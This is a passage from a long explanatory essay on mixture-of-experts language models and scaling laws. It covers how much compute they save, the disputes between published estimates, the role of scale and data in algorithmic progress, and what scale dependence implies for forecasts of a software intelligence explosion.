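Training can adjust the router because the weights multiply the experts' outputs. If a smaller contribution from expert 3 would have improved the prediction, training lowers its score. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, point out that this adjusts the weights of the chosen experts without directly optimising the choice. The method works well even though the calculation leaves out what an unchosen expert such as expert 2 would have contributed.

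Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, and the others hardly learn anything. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty that grows as the tokens spread less evenly. Nakamura and colleagues multiplied this penalty by 0.01 before adding it to the ordinary loss, so that good predictions still counted for far more than an even spread. Another method, BASE, reassigns the tokens so that every expert gets the same number. Hash routing needs no learned router. In one version, the program divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to pick the expert.

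*DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that combines these methods. The first few layers use hash routing. The rest use a learned router, which DeepSeek balances without an extra loss except for a slight penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

DeepSeek's models also have a shared expert in each layer, which processes every token. It can learn what is useful for all tokens, so the other experts don't each have to learn it. The benefit seems to be small. Nakamura and colleagues left shared experts out after preliminary tests showed no meaningful difference at equal compute.

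### Active and total parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The table compares it with two hypothetical dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The estimates use 2N FLOP to process a token and 6ND FLOP to train, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They exclude the extra compute for attention over long texts.

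| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Dense, 1.6 trillion parameters | Dense, 49 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP to process one token | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹² | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| FLOP to train on 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Memory for the parameters, at 4 bits each | 800 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes | 25 gigabytes |

V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, so it needs about a thirty-third of the compute of a dense model of equal size. Its compute-equivalent gain is smaller than 33, because the dense model would almost certainly be better. The gain depends on the size of the dense model that V4-Pro matches, which is somewhere between 49 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier and much smaller model, DeepSeekMoE, which had 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion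 active, and was about as good as a dense model with 7 billion. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the gain was about 2.5, while the ratio of total to active parameters was 5.7.

Neither the total nor the active parameter count is therefore a safe value for N in the Chinchilla formula. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) proves worst-case bounds in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* in which the error depends mainly on the active parameters, but says real models can do better if the router learns to specialise its experts. Because theory offers only limited help, researchers have had to measure the compute saving.

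### The dispute over large models

Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought sparse MoE layers to language modelling in 2017, placing them between layers of an LSTM. Google researchers then used them in transformers. The Switch Transformer of 2021 cut the number of experts per token to one, although Shazeer's team had suspected that a router needed more than one to learn.

By then it was clear that MoE layers could help, but not whether they would go on helping as models grew. Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained 168 models with three routing methods and up to 512 experts per layer, and fitted this law:

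log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

L is the loss, and N is the number of active parameters. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that its effect levels off when there are several hundred. The term with c lets the benefit of extra experts depend on the size of the model. Because c is positive, experts help less as N grows. With the constants for the best routing method, 64 experts make a model with 100 million active parameters as good as a dense model 4.6 times its size. At 10 billion active parameters the factor is 2.1, and at 937 billion the advantage disappears. For the other two methods, it disappears at about 85 billion.

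Every model in the study was trained on 130 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to N and these factors are also compute-equivalent gains. But that is very little text for a large model. With 937 billion active parameters, it comes to 0.14 tokens per parameter, less than a hundredth of the Chinchilla ratio. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for that amount of text, and that the cutoff would probably rise with more training text.

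Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the amount of text vary, from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts, which earlier studies had mostly kept as large as an ordinary feed-forward network. Suppose a layer uses one of four experts for each token, which gives the router four choices. If you split each expert in half and let the router pick two of the eight halves, the experts do the same amount of work, but the router now has 28 possible combinations. Krajewski and colleagues call the number of pieces the granularity, G, and add it to the Chinchilla formula:

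L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

N is now the total number of parameters. In the fit, raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the penalty for limited model size by about 8 percent. Raising it further helps little and gives the router more scores to compute. When the team measured training in wall-clock time, a small model did best with G = 8, because at 16 the time spent on routing outweighed the benefit.

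From this law they calculated that an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that beyond 10²⁵ FLOP the dense model would need more than 40 times as much. The saving would then grow with scale, whereas Clark and colleagues had found that it shrank. The 40-fold figure is a very long extrapolation, because by the 6ND rule no MoE run in the study used much more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest models had 3.7 billion parameters in total, of which fewer than 100 million would have been active.

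Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fixed amount of training text in the earlier study. They argue that MoE models need longer training before they outperform dense models, so a large MoE model trained on too little text can do worse than a dense one. This is plausible, but their own fitted formulas predict that the MoE model does better at every size when trained on 130 billion tokens.

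Tian and colleagues provide better support. They worked out the best balance between model size and amount of training text for each kind of model. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their formulas give 34 billion tokens for an MoE model and 22 billion for a dense one, so training both on the same amount of text can leave the MoE model undertrained. Their loss curves also show a large MoE run starting more slowly than a dense one and catching up later.

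### How sparse a model should be

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied sparsity, the share of experts that a model leaves unused for each token. They trained models at several fixed compute budgets and found that the best sparsity depends on whether total parameters are limited.

With no limit on total parameters, sparser models did better at every compute budget tested. As sparsity rose, the best model for a given budget had more parameters in total but used fewer per token, which left compute for training on more text.

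When the total number of parameters is limited, a model can be too sparse. A 10-billion-parameter model with a training budget of 10²⁰ FLOP can train on about 17 billion tokens if a tenth of its parameters are active. Reducing the active share to a hundredth raises that to 170 billion tokens, but only 100 million parameters then work on each token. Abnar and colleagues found that loss is lowest at an intermediate sparsity, which rises with model size. They describe this best sparsity as falling with compute in one passage and rising in another. Falling fits their reasoning better, because they found that too much sparsity hurts models that are small for their compute budget, and a model of fixed size becomes small for its budget as compute grows.

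They summarise the results in a version of the Chinchilla formula with two extra terms:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

N is again the total number of parameters, and 1 − S is roughly the share in use. The third term gives sparsity its own effect, and the fourth lets that effect depend on model size. To check the formula, the team fitted it without any of the models at 98 percent sparsity and then predicted those models' losses.

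### The efficiency-leverage law

The most detailed study of the saving itself comes from Tian and colleagues, the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, who trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They define "efficiency leverage" as

EL = C_dense / C_MoE

where the two values of C are the compute that a dense design and an MoE design need to reach the same loss. This is the compute-equivalent gain under another name, calculated the way Davidson and colleagues did.

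The team first looked for good training settings for each kind of model. This mattered because settings alone had shifted the exponents in the older dispute between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws. MoE models needed larger batches, probably because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. The team then varied one feature at a time from a baseline design with 2 of 64 experts active, plus a shared expert. Most of these experiments used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

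| Feature | Range tested | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of experts active | 0.8 to 100% | The smaller the share, the lower the loss, at every budget |
| Granularity | 2 to 16 | Lowest at around 12 |
| Shared experts, as a share of active ones | 0 to 83% | Lowest at a small share, so one shared expert is enough in large runs |
| Ordinary layers in place of the first few MoE layers | 1 to 3 of 60 | Little change |
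| Attention's share of the compute | 20 to 50% | Little change |

Granularity, G, is defined slightly differently here, so an expert is half as large as it would be under Krajewski and colleagues' definition at the same G. The share of active experts, A, differs from the share of active parameters because every token uses attention and other common parts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 7 of the 385 experts in a layer, counting the shared one, so its A is 1.8 percent, though 3 percent of its parameters are active.

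Only the first two features and the compute budget went into the final formula:

EL = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

The constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Â is A adjusted so that the gain doesn't grow without limit as A approaches zero. With the published constants, Â is almost exactly A + 0.0163. The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but using base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduces its published prediction.

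For a model with 3.1 percent of its experts active and a granularity of 12, trained with 10²² FLOP, Â is 0.0473. The compute part of the exponent is 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22, or −0.444, and granularity contributes −0.205. The gain is therefore 0.0473 to the power −0.649, or about 7.2. With a granularity of 2, it would be 5.3. The table gives the gain for other values of A and C, all at a granularity of 12.

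| Share of experts active | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 3.1% | 4.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8% | 6.3 | 11.2 | 19.7 |

In the middle row, ten times the compute raises the gain by about a quarter. Only the first column lies within the range of the experiments, and 10²⁴ FLOP is more than 3,000 times the largest of them. The growth may well continue that far, but nothing in the study shows that it does. (Researchers also disagree about how much of the field's past progress MoE models explain.)

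At 10²⁰ FLOP, where Krajewski and colleagues had estimated a gain of 20, this formula gives 4.5. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the definition of granularity, the older study's use of the same training settings for every run, and its sparser design, with about 1.6 percent of experts active. The sparser design can't explain much, because cutting the active share from 3.1 to 1.6 percent in the new formula raises the gain only from 4.5 to 5.5. I trust the lower figures more, mainly because Tian and colleagues tuned the training settings for both kinds of model.

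### A small MoE model against a dense one

Tian and colleagues then tested their prediction on a larger run. They built Ling-mini-beta, which has 384 experts per layer, of which 12 are active, plus one shared expert. They trained it and a dense model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The scores below are in percent.

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
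| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Training compute, by the 6ND rule | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Average of 34 tests | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53.1 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 29.8 | 23.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 31.7 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 51.8 | 35.4 |

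The MoE model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute, as the formula had predicted. This is the best evidence for the size of the saving, because both models used the same data and the team made the prediction before the run. But the final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the paper is inconsistent about which was lower. A difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to very roughly 20 percent of the compute under the corrected Chinchilla constants, so the true saving could be anywhere from a factor of 6 to 9.

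The test scores are noisier than the average suggests. HumanEval-Plus has the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, so a model should not score higher on it, but both models did. The prompts or scoring must have differed between the two tests. HumanEval-Plus accounts for about a third of the MoE model's average lead. The dense model led by 12 points on BBH.

Both models were also trained on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, with 164 tokens per parameter for the dense one. Developers often train this way, so the comparison is realistic, but it doesn't show what the gain would be if each model had the best ratio of parameters to training tokens for its compute budget.

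### Memory and communication

All these estimates count only FLOP, but MoE models need more of other resources, most obviously memory. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill nearly six chips, while a dense model with the same compute per token would fit on one.

A server handles many tokens at once, so its chips have to hold all the experts and keep reading most of them from memory, even though each token needs only a few. If 100 tokens each choose 6 of 384 experts independently, together they will use about 79 percent of the experts in a layer. A thousand tokens will use practically all of them.

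Spreading a layer's experts over many chips also adds communication, because in every MoE layer each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. For V4, DeepSeek wrote software that moves this data while the chips are computing, so that they spend less time waiting. DeepSeek also removed a limit on how many machines a token's experts could be on, which meant reorganising how it divided the work between machines.

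In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking compute per token, active parameters and total parameters. These mostly rise together in a dense model, but in an MoE model one can change while another stays nearly the same. Three of their designs needed nearly the same compute per token but ranged from 5.3 to 10 billion total parameters. Anyone choosing among them with a law based only on compute would pick the one with the lowest loss, even if it needed twice the memory.

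The design with the lowest loss per FLOP is therefore not always the best one for a particular set of chips, as *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) also argues. But the exact design seems to matter less as models grow. Wan and colleagues trained more than 670 MoE models with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and found that the range of nearly optimal designs widened with compute. If this continues, the developer of a large model can choose a design that suits the hardware with little increase in loss.

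MoE models can also be useful when memory is limited. Tian and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues found that MoE models can beat dense models even with the same memory or the same total number of parameters. They can do so because an MoE model can train on more text than a dense model of the same size for the same compute.

Combining all these factors in one law is hard. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier MoE laws and finds that none covers all the variables it treats as important. But Wan and colleagues point out that every added variable brings more constants to estimate, which takes more training runs.

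### Lower loss and worse mathematics

Loss can also be a misleading measure of the value of extra experts. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on the same 125 billion tokens. About a quarter of the text was mathematics. With everything else fixed, adding experts always lowered the loss. Scores also rose steadily on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene.

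Adding experts improved scores on the word problems in GSM8K only up to a point, after which scores could fall even as the loss kept improving. The researchers saw the same pattern on altered versions of these problems and, after training another set of models mostly on Python code, on two programming tests. Sparser models still did better at mathematics among models with few active parameters, but denser models did better among those with more.

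One likely reason is that each expert is trained on too little text. Of the 125 billion training tokens, an expert processes about 31 billion on average when 2 of 8 experts are active, but only about 1 billion when 2 of 256 are active. That may be enough to store facts but not to learn a method that works on new problems. Mathematical performance peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. The other likely reason is compute per token. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, models that used more experts for each token were better at reasoning.

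Abnar and colleagues had found a milder version of this. On most tests, models with the same loss did equally well regardless of sparsity, but on reading comprehension the sparser ones did worse. They suspected that these models did too little computation per token. This fits the theory of why written steps help, because the experts in a layer run in parallel, and adding more doesn't let the model perform more steps in sequence.

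To see whether later improvements would close the gap, Nakamura and colleagues also trained the models on GSM8K with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Separately, they took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts per question. Both methods raised scores overall, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer.

With eight experts active, the decline shrank as the number of votes grew, but with two active it got worse. When the team removed GSM8K's training problems and imitations of them from the pre-training text, the decline remained, but the pattern after reinforcement learning changed somewhat. The reinforcement learning lasted only 105 steps, with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason at length. Abnar and colleagues found that prompting for a chain of thought helped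 MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. This need not conflict with the voting results, because voting only repeats the same kind of attempt, while a longer chain adds sequential steps.

The decline may also depend on the shortage of text. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more training data the best design would be sparser, even for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is very sparse, but it was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 for each of its 1.6 trillion total parameters. That is close to the ratio at which the small models did best at mathematics. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. DeepSeek reports that Flash does worse than Pro on knowledge tasks but gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it is allowed to reason for longer.

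## How far the gains depend on scale

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models seem to save more compute as training runs get larger. If other techniques behave the same way, some of the progress that people credit to new methods would come from using a few methods in ever larger runs, and that progress would end when the runs stopped growing.

### How one invention can look like yearly progress

On a graph of reducible loss (the part above E in the Chinchilla formula) against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, models that follow a power law form a straight line sloping down. A technique that halves the compute needed at every size moves the line to the left without changing its slope. A technique can also make the line steeper, in which case the horizontal distance between the old and new lines, which is the compute-equivalent gain, widens as compute grows.

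If the old method's reducible loss is a₁/C^α₁ and the new method's is a₂/C^α₂, the gain for a new model trained with compute C is

gain = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

With equal exponents, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If α₂ is larger, the gain keeps growing with C.

Suppose a transformer is 20 times as efficient as an LSTM in training runs of the size used in 2018, and 200 times as efficient in runs of the size used in 2025. If developers switch to transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the size of their runs, the efficiency of each year's models measured against LSTMs still rises tenfold in seven years, or 39 percent a year, even though the method has not improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why some published rates of progress look so high.

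Researchers can rarely separate the two effects using data on released models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate of progress from benchmark scores. It acknowledges that this rate may depend on scale but, for lack of data, assumes that it doesn't.

### Transformers against LSTMs

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to identify the sources of that reduction.

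The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each ablation undid one improvement, and the table gives the gain from each.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the values in a layer before attention instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way of marking the order of tokens (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, the step that makes each layer's output nonlinear | 1.17 |
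| A different schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain was smaller than the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the individual gains, including the switch from LSTMs, would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. These measurements come from lines fitted to many runs. Individual training curves gave 5.9 and 2.7 respectively, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, in which case the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

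The gains measured at small scale, multiplied by published estimates for MoE, better data and better tokenisation, came to a factor of only about 76. This left a factor of about 290 unexplained, so the team looked for gains that grow with compute. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer without the four later changes, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

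The later changes therefore hardly affect the slope, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers makes it much steeper. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9-fold at a loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29-fold at a lower loss that takes roughly 30 times as much compute.

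The team also identified a second scale-dependent change, the move from Kaplan's proportions of parameters and text to Chinchilla's. They calculated its gain without training any models:

M(C) = C / C*

C* is the compute that a model with Chinchilla's proportions needs to match a model with Kaplan's proportions trained with compute C. The gain, C/C*, is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a model that follows Kaplan's rule has 1.2 trillion parameters but trains on only 140 billion tokens of text. The calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants, which later work corrected, and assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule until 2022.

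Finally, the team extended all these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including a factor of 2 for MoE | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured as a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent. The total gain is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate of 22,000.

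The rate of progress also depends on the reference model. In this reconstruction, the gain of each year's MoE transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year as training runs grow. The same models have a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary dense transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Rapid progress relative to an old baseline therefore does not guarantee that methods are improving on current ones.

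### Weak points in the extrapolation

None of the LSTMs used more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate of 3,360 extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still passing through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the estimate of their share, 88 percent, is more robust than the estimate of the total. At the scale of 2017, the estimated gain from the transformer is 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues found by another method. This agreement gives some support to the first part of the extrapolation, but not to the rest.

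The LSTM's exponent may also be wrong. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Porian and colleagues found that tuning could change a fitted exponent substantially, so better settings could make the LSTM's line steeper. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on tokens late in a passage, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

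The list of innovations is also short. The team took the MoE gain from other papers and entered it as a constant 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) argues that this is too low, citing the larger and growing gains estimated by Tian and colleagues and by Krajewski and colleagues. Replacing the 2 with Tian and colleagues' 7.2 would raise the total to about 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would make up 97 percent of it.

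Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of scaling MoE models may be scale-dependent, but say these fall outside their study period, which ends in 2023. A low figure is therefore reasonable for a history of those years. The larger, growing figure is better for forecasts because current models use the newer designs.

### Finding large-scale techniques in small experiments

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2025, mostly from published results. Their paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classes the transformer and MoE as compute-dependent, meaning that most of the benefit comes at high compute. They estimate gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and about 7 for MoE. Their compute-independent class includes rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the attention calculation. In tests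 on small GPT-2-style models, these techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5.

The experiments only weakly support the distinction. They tested just one compute-dependent technique, multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model writes an answer. Nobody would expect it to lower the training loss, so the fact that it didn't do so in small models doesn't show that it needs scale.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the same work, that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But the two main models in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, used only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training, less than a millionth of the compute in today's largest runs. MoE layers and multi-query attention also first proved useful in small experiments. Researchers can discover a technique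 in small runs even if it is most valuable in large ones, especially if they compare scaling slopes instead of scores at one size, as Gundlach and colleagues did when they found the transformer's steeper slope with tiny models.

Josephson replies to a related objection that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outside researchers have. The transformer may also be an unusually easy case, because such a large improvement is hard to miss. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers can therefore find promising ideas in small experiments, but they still need larger runs to learn which ones work at scale.

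### Better data as another explanation

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which isn't comparable between models trained on different texts, so their experiments leave out improvements in data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that better data explains much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess for the yearly rate of progress, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

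Ho relies partly on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which compares Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, while Alibaba's training data for Qwen3 included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no important benchmark tests that. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency may therefore come from choosing training data that targets the abilities benchmarks measure.

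Distillation can add a lot to such figures. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. However, some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find fast progress. Ho concludes that both data and scale dependence matter, and points out that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

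Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of web text from the same years and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, to avoid comparing losses across datasets. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

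Patel and Han found that the two effects on the scores were mostly additive. The compute gains overlapped more, so multiplying the separate gains would give too high a total, as in the ablations. The combined gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44.

The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs carefully chosen training data, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought mentions, reports that filtering helps at low compute but makes results worse when compute is plentiful. Better recipes also made large runs possible by preventing training from breaking down, and a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

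The experiment used only collections of existing text, so it provides no evidence about synthetic data. It does show that better data can matter more than better algorithms at small scale, which is a reason not to attribute all the missing efficiency to steeper slopes.

### What the three techniques need

For chain of thought, MoE and synthetic data, "needs scale" can mean needing a capable model, a strong teacher or a large training run. The table applies this distinction to the evidence so far.

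| Technique | Capable model | Strong teacher | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Needed, to write sound steps | Not needed | Needed only as a way to get a capable model |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | Needed, to succeed at least sometimes | Not needed, but very useful for small models | Probably helps, though public evidence is thin |
| Problems with a reliable checker | Can be small | Not needed | Not needed, but generating and searching can take a lot of compute |
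| Rewritten web text | The rewriter can be small | Useful if it adds knowledge missing from the text | Gain can grow or almost vanish, depending on the text |
| MoE | Not needed | Not needed | Gain grows with the run, and the experts need plenty of text |

Chain-of-thought prompting now works on smaller models than it once did. The smallest PaLM model gained nothing from it on grade-school word problems, while a newer Llama 3.1 model of about the same size gained a lot. The gain therefore depends mainly on the model's ability, which better data can improve without making the model larger.

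Forethought expects reinforcement learning on chains of thought to depend strongly on scale, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence. One of DeepSeek's small models did much better when it learned from R1's answers than when it was trained directly with reinforcement learning, so a technique that seems to need a large model may need one only at some stage of the process.

AlphaGeometry is the clearest case of a gain without a large model, though generating its training data and searching for proofs took a lot of compute. Rewritten web text is harder to classify because the gain implied by Roberts and colleagues' scaling law grows with compute, but most of the benefit disappeared when they started with better web text.

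### If training compute stopped growing

If the largest training runs stayed at their present size, models would keep the gains they already have, but the same techniques would no longer produce larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress since 2012 is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and by 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. It finds that frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold. Developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed to reach the same ability, so some could improve a lot without more compute by adopting others' methods.

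Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme form of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, capability depends on the quality of the algorithms, A, and training compute, T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until T grows. In the usual model, capability is A × T, so better algorithms always help.

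The same researchers give a reason to doubt that a real halt would be so complete. Developers may have found techniques that favour large runs because they expected their runs to grow. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for techniques that use it more efficiently, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

This matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better researchers and speeds up progress without more computing hardware. Many models of this process depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1, because improvements then become harder to find faster than the AI systems improve.

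Scale dependence makes past estimates of r too high, because growing compute raised the measured efficiency of old inventions. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the error is probably small in companies' own estimates. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain.

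For an intelligence explosion, the relevant gain is the one at fixed compute. To measure it, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two original models. Both sets of algorithms also include the transformer, so its growing lead over LSTMs does not affect the comparison.

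A modest correction can still matter. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of the gain, so correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about 24 percent, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their progress. His argument is a weaker defense of public estimates that cover many years, because compute grew by several orders of magnitude over those periods.

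Cunningham and colleagues use such a long-run estimate. In their rough calibration, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. They estimate that the current gain is around 9 percent per point and probably rising. If scale dependence made the returns to research a quarter lower than they assume, the required gain would rise to about 20 percent.

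Ho disagrees with Davidson and sees scale dependence as a serious bottleneck. Existing models of an intelligence explosion count some progress as the result of research effort when it may have come from larger training runs, and Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible. Automated researchers might find techniques that help greatly at current scale, or improve the data and tasks used in reinforcement learning, where the argument about steeper slopes may not apply.

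Forethought's notes add that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new techniques worth using, past progress is a poor guide to how many are available at the next level. AI researchers limited to runs of 10³² FLOP might find many techniques that are useless at 10²⁷. Companies could settle part of the disagreement by publishing the comparison Davidson describes, in which each year's algorithms are also used to train models with the previous year's compute.

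## The argument for forecasting from scaling laws alone

If models improve predictably with compute, and companies keep adding compute at a steady rate, it should be possible to work out when AI will reach a given ability. This reasoning has four premises:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. A model's loss predicts what it can do.
3. Developers keep using the same methods.
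4. The compute in the largest training runs grows at a known rate.

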